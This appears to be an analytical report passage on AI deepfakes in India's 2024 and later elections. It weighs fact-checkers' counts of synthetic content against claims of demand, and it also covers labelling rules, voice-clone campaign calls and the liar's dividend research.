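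Intermediaries must label synthetic content prominently and attach information about its origin. They have three hours, down from 36, to remove content that a court or the government has declared illegal, and two hours to remove particularly sensitive material such as non-consensual nudity and deepfakes. Social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answer, according to BestMediaInfo. A platform that fails in its duties risks losing safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post, though Outlook Business noted that only a court can take that away.

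This scheme largely leaves out the maker. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) explains that the labelling duty covers intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic content as well as those that spread it. On that reading, the companies behind the subscription apps Pal described would have to label what he made with them, although critics of the draft doubted that AI generators count as intermediaries. Jadoun told The New York Times that he used open-source systems and added his own code. A maker who works that way on his own computer has no outside company to label the result.

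WhatsApp is an intermediary, but end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading the messages it carries. It cannot check whether a video is synthetic, and it learns of an illegal one only if a recipient complains or an authority finds a copy. Meghna Bal of the Esya Centre, a technology policy institute in Delhi, described a proposed workaround to Outlook Business, in which the app would compare each file with a database of prohibited files before sending it. A newly made fake would not be in the database, and Bal said it was unclear how the method could work for deepfakes and that it would still breach users' privacy.

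The ministry proposed further changes on 30 March 2026. Mohanty (2026) reports in *Spot the difference* that labels would have to stay visible throughout a video and that platforms would face stronger traceability requirements. The 2021 rules already allow the government to demand the identity of a message's original sender. WhatsApp challenged that power in the Delhi High Court, arguing that tracing one message would mean monitoring all of them. Even where tracing works, it identifies the account that first sent the fake, which could be a burner, not the person who made or paid for it.

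## What was found in circulation

Fact-checkers and academics who looked for AI-generated election material in 2024 found less than one would expect from Jadoun's interviews. Those who reported a share found that AI accounted for roughly 1% to 5% of what they examined. These findings don't directly contradict Jadoun, because he was counting requests, and a small share of all misinformation could still amount to several hundred fakes.

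### The counts

In its *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024), the Indian fact-checking website BOOM sorted the 258 election fact-checks it published in English, Hindi and Bangla between 1 March and 31 May. Twelve, just under 5%, involved AI: nine voice clones and three other deepfakes. Another 111 dealt with old or unrelated footage and pictures passed off as recent, and 53 with cropped or edited material.

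This count covers only what BOOM noticed and chose to check, in English and two of India's 22 official languages. Just over half of the claims had appeared on verified social media accounts, so they were fairly easy to find. BOOM would probably have missed a fake sent to a few WhatsApp groups.

Other fact-checkers found much the same. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 items between 1 February and 4 June, most commonly cheapfakes, edited videos and old footage. Gupta and Mathews (2024), in *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, report that only 2% of the stories reviewed by Project Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking collective, concerned deepfakes or other AI content. But the Global Investigative Journalism Network lists BOOM among Shakti's members, so Shakti's count probably overlaps with BOOM's.

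Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University studied messages on WhatsApp, which fact-checkers cannot search. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* reports that about 400 people in rural India donated messages from more than 1,000 groups. Garimella kept the about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, and examined each by hand. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were AI-generated. They included pictures of an imaginary railway station in Ayodhya and a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. None of the paper's examples shows a candidate saying or doing something invented.

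The donors were a convenience sample, and the messages date from before the 2023 state elections and the 2024 national campaign. The method would also miss anything personalised. A video that greets one voter by name is unlikely to go viral, so Garimella would not have seen Polymath's products.

The better-known figure of 1% came later, during the election, when Garimella told Context (*'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, 2024) that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. This was an informal estimate, given without a sample size. Gupta and Mathews cite the same share from a study of 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, which would be about 19 of its 1,858 viral messages. The study's location and method are so similar to Garimella's that the samples may overlap.

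In March 2024, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened a WhatsApp tipline and asked the public to send in audio and video they suspected of being AI-generated. If at least three detection tools indicated that a file was AI-generated, the unit passed it to forensic experts. In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina (2024), reported that it had reviewed hundreds of files, and that deepfakes were less common than videos with a synthetic audio track. Raina gave no percentages, but told Context that simple methods accounted for most of the manipulation.

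That is surprising because the senders already suspected AI, so the tipline should have received a higher proportion of deepfakes than was in general circulation. But people don't send in fakes that have fooled them. The unit also didn't accept images, and it classed a cloned voice over ordinary pictures as a cheapfake, whereas BOOM counted voice clones as AI.

The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) reviewed 1,536 news articles from 1 January to 30 June 2024 and found 62 separate AI-related cases. The ratio between those numbers means little, since several articles can cover one case and reporters prefer novel ones. Not all 62 cases were fakes of rivals, and the trends DGAP drew from them include personalised messages and live translation of Modi's speeches. The accompanying policy paper, *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024),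 tabulates seven cases, and in five of them a party or party worker was using AI for its own campaign.

The largest count came from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, which runs a detection tool called Itisaar. Professor Mayank Vatsa told Rebelo that his department there had expected 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months and had processed 800 to 1,000. That is at most 2% of the forecast, but more than three times the 250 messages Jadoun told WIRED he had received. Some of the 800 to 1,000 may have been duplicates, scams or satire. The number of requests to Jadoun and the number of fakes in circulation may still have been similar in order of magnitude, and both much smaller than the number of mislabelled old videos.

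### Cloned voices and an edited speech

As voting began in April, videos spread in which the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Modi. New Lines Magazine reported that Singh had praised the prime minister in the original footage. According to Index on Censorship, the fake used a clone of his voice to attack Modi over unemployment and inflation and urge people to support Congress. The two actors' clips were viewed more than half a million times, according to The Week's *What do Bollywood deepfakes mean for global democracy?*

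WIRED reported that many official Congress accounts had shared cloned celebrity endorsements, which drew warnings from the election watchdog and at least three police complaints. Sharing the fakes doesn't establish who made them. Both actors filed cases, and by September 2024 Gupta and Mathews had found no official update on either. Jadoun said clients wanted fakes of the rival politician, but these impersonate celebrities.

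Three more voice clones appeared just before Delhi voted on 25 May. Two videos used the cloned voices of Hindi news anchors, with fake graphics, to show Mahabal Mishra of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) leading the polls in West Delhi. Rebelo found that a Facebook page called West Delhi Welfare Society had spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees ($54 to $60) promoting each one. The videos were presumably meant to persuade voters that Mishra was winning.

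The third clone was a fake "leaked" phone call between Swati Maliwal, an AAP member of parliament, and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. Maliwal had accused an aide of the party's leader, Arvind Kejriwal, of assaulting her, and the party denied it. In the call, her cloned voice described the alleged assault and asked Rathee not to make a video about it. One post of the audio on X had more than 91,600 views. BOOM ran the recording through two detection tools, and both identified it as AI-generated.

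The Maliwal call is the closest match to the voice-clone requests Jadoun described. It also resembles the fabricated phone calls that one firm offered an undercover India Today reporter five months earlier, according to the outlet.

Video deepfakes of politicians were rarer. Jacob describes one in which Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads a Muslim-based party, appeared to recite a Hindu hymn. In the real speech he was discussing beef exports.

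These reviews describe no pornographic fakes of candidates, although Jadoun said clients asked for them. Gupta and Mathews list sexual deepfakes among the campaign's dangers, but their evidence of demand comes from an unnamed "AI expert" whose account of refusing requests matches Jadoun's. The lack of examples is weak evidence that none existed, because victims have good reason not to report such videos, and fact-checkers not to publicise them.

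The most consequential fake of the campaign probably involved no AI. In late April, a video appeared to show the home minister, Amit Shah, promising to end reservations (quotas in government jobs and education) for disadvantaged castes and tribes. BOOM traced it to a speech from the 2023 Telangana campaign, in which Shah had promised to end reservations for Muslims. New Lines Magazine reported that Shah accused Congress of making a deepfake, but fact-checkers told Context that somebody had doctored the old footage with basic editing tools. New Lines also reported that the episode prompted the Election Commission's warning to parties about AI.

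### Authorised calls and the "net positive" argument

Authorised deepfakes circulated on a larger scale. One of India's largest business messaging operators told WIRED that more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls were made in the two months before voting began in April. That is about one for every 19 registered voters, though some people surely got several. One company, iToConnect, said it made 25 million calls in two southern states in the two weeks before the election. WIRED did not make clear whether the 50 million includes those calls.

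Later writers have repeated the 50 million figure, but its only source is one operator with an interest in making the trade look big. It is not comparable with BOOM's count of 12 fakes, because it counts deliveries rather than distinct items. The half a million views of the Bollywood clips are a closer comparison, at 1% of 50 million, but they leave out copies on WhatsApp, and the comparison treats an unanswered call as equal to a viewing.

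Joyojeet Pal, the University of Michigan researcher, told Sky News that people had feared adversarial deepfakes, but "what we are seeing is the opposite". He said campaigns were mostly using artificial content in their own interest. The call volumes and DGAP's cases fit his view.

Vandinika Shukla and the security technologist Bruce Schneier call AI "a net positive for democracy" in *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (Schneier on Security, 2024). They argue that campaigns used it mainly to connect with voters, and that translation and personal calls made politics more accessible to rural and poorer people. They suggest that voters could eventually use the same systems to put their demands to representatives. They acknowledge that AI was also used for hostile purposes, including conveying violent rhetoric against Muslims, but attribute the harm to the rhetoric rather than the tools.

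The case for translation is strong, because a Tamil speaker who hears Modi's Hindi speech in Tamil learns what he said and knows that he gave the speech in another language. The case for calls is weaker. Shukla and Schneier discuss them under the heading "Deepfakes without the deception", yet iToConnect's evidence that its 2023 calls worked was that delighted voters turned up at party offices, unaware that they had been listening to a machine. Most of the 2024 calls were also one-way, according to WIRED, so the dialogue that Shukla and Schneier value was still mostly a possibility.

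Dhanuraj and colleagues raise a separate objection about the personal data used to target messages. A party that knows which benefits a household receives can tailor its appeal in ways that voters can't see or compare, even if the message is labelled "AI-generated".

The BJP unexpectedly lost its majority, which Shukla and Schneier also say highlights AI's potential for good. The result alone doesn't show that AI caused it, and no study they cite measures an effect on votes. The evidence supports the narrower claim that most of the AI content campaigns paid for was promotional. Whether that content helped democracy depends on how many recipients understood what they were hearing, which nobody has measured.

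### Why so few hostile fakes turned up

If demand was as strong as Jadoun said, something must have kept the fakes out of circulation or out of sight. The explanation most flattering to makers, that they refused the work, is probably the weakest. India Today reported that other firms were offering hostile work, and Jadoun himself undercut the idea when he told Rebelo that "even a 10 year old kid" could now produce something like the Maliwal call. He also said that for unethical jobs parties "are not reaching out to any companies" because the tools were so accessible.

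That remark is hard to reconcile with his other interviews that spring, in which he described being approached constantly for such jobs. He may have meant that parties had stopped asking by late May, or only that they no longer needed to ask. Either way, a refusal from Polymath would have done little to stop a determined client.

The low price and ease of cheapfakes explain more. Old, mislabelled or edited material made up 164 of BOOM's 258 fact-checks, nearly two-thirds. Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News told Context that people recognise a digitally resurrected leader as propaganda but are more likely to believe a real video with a false label. The Shah video, made without AI, caused a national row. Garimella says that distribution is harder than production, and that the BJP had spent years building a WhatsApp network that worked well with ordinary content. Anyone who wanted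 a deepfake could have settled for a cheapfake at little cost, though this evidence doesn't show that anyone did.

Language also made the more ambitious fakes harder to produce. Vatsa told Rebelo that most research had focused on English, and that convincing lip-synced video in Hindi or other Indian languages still needed investment and a dedicated team. Jadoun's five-dollar fakes were voice clones and simple face swaps. This would explain why BOOM found three times as many voice clones as other deepfakes.

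Claims about private circulation are harder to test. The anonymous consultants who spoke to Outlook Business said the worst material went to WhatsApp groups, and almost every count described here, except Garimella's, depends on somebody making a fake public. His result is evidence against widespread but unnoticed viral deepfakes in the villages he sampled in 2023, but it is weak evidence about whether a campaign posted a fake directly in a few dozen chosen groups in May 2024.

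Detection was imperfect. Raina says that tools struggle with synthetic speech, especially when it is mixed with music or background noise, and voice clones were the most common kind of fake. The journalist Nilesh Christopher told New Lines Magazine that fact-checkers settled every disputed item within about two days, but that covers only the items somebody disputed. Even so, for AI fakes to match the amount of old and unrelated material in BOOM's review, the site would have had to miss more than eight AI fakes for every one it caught.

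Fact-checkers also deliberately left out much AI content. Rebelo reported that the BJP used a network of shadow pages on Facebook and Instagram to post satirical AI videos of its rivals, and that vague platform rules let the videos avoid fact-checking. Many viewers would have taken them as jokes, but a count of false claims will miss such hostile material even when millions can see it.

The last possibility is that Jadoun exaggerated. The counts can't settle this, because many genuine requests could have produced very few videos. An enquiry from a burner account may not lead to a video because of price, nerves or lost interest. The Maliwal call shows that somebody wanted the kind of fake he described, but not how many people did.

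### Whether politicians gain by calling a scandal fake

Fact-checking sites such as BOOM look for false material, so their counts are of little use in measuring the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. WIRED and Rebelo both reported that some Indian politicians had dismissed genuine recordings as deepfakes, but neither measured whether it helped them. The best evidence on whether such claims help politicians comes from the United States.

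*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 adults in the United States between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some read a transcript, and in two experiments others watched the video. In four experiments the politician then either stayed silent or claimed that the story was false. In one version of the claim the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

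Politicians gained support by lying in response to a written report. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21, which political psychologists would consider small to medium effects. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even voters from the opposing party became less opposed to the politician. A false claim also won more support than an apology.

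Neither blaming opponents nor appealing to uncertainty helped against video in the first experiment. In the repeat 21 months later, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while appealing to uncertainty again had no effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of deepfakes may explain the change, as the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. They also note that the repeat took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high.

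A politician caught on video has some reason to want more than a bare denial, which may be why Jadoun's caller asked for a second version of his sex tape. Schiff and colleagues did not test a denial backed by a planted fake, so it is unknown whether the caller's plan would have worked.

These results are limited evidence about India. The participants were Americans choosing between two parties, and the scandals involved insensitive remarks rather than sex or bribery. The experiments did not test audio alone, the format behind many Indian disputes. They also predate the cheap voice cloning of 2024, and a video that seemed hard to fake in 2021 may not seem so now. If the gap between text and video depends on people trusting what they see, it has probably narrowed.

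### Elections since 2024

Archis Chowdhury, a senior correspondent at BOOM, told New Lines Magazine after the 2024 vote that AI's share of disinformation would keep rising. Older methods also remained in use. BOOM published 40 fact-checks on the state elections in late 2024, and one of its examples is a cropped video in which the Maharashtra politician Uddhav Thackeray seemed to admit to eating beef.

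By the Delhi and Bihar elections of 2025, BOOM had concluded that synthetic media had gone from a marginal novelty to a central tool of disinformation, according to Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*. In Bihar, fact-checkers documented deepfakes of senior politicians, including the state's chief minister, Nitish Kumar, and Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. Another video falsely showed the actor Manoj Bajpayee endorsing the opposition Rashtriya Janata Dal, much as earlier fakes had shown Khan and Singh endorsing Congress.

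Alt News fact-checked 39 AI-generated videos and images in 2025 and found that parties, politicians or the media had actively amplified 10 of them. That count covers the whole year, not only elections, so it isn't comparable with BOOM's 12 in three months. The Election Commission seems to have noticed a change too. Its October 2025 advisory, as Waghre records, cited the misuse of "hyper-realistic" synthetic content, while its January advisory had mentioned only growing use.

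Hostile deepfakes have therefore very likely become more common since 2024, though nobody has repeated the count with the same method to show by how much. There is even less evidence from the 2026 state elections. In January of that year, before those votes, the disinformation researcher DiResta (2026) judged in *Democracy vs Deepfakes* that generative AI was neither an apocalypse for Indian elections nor "just noise".
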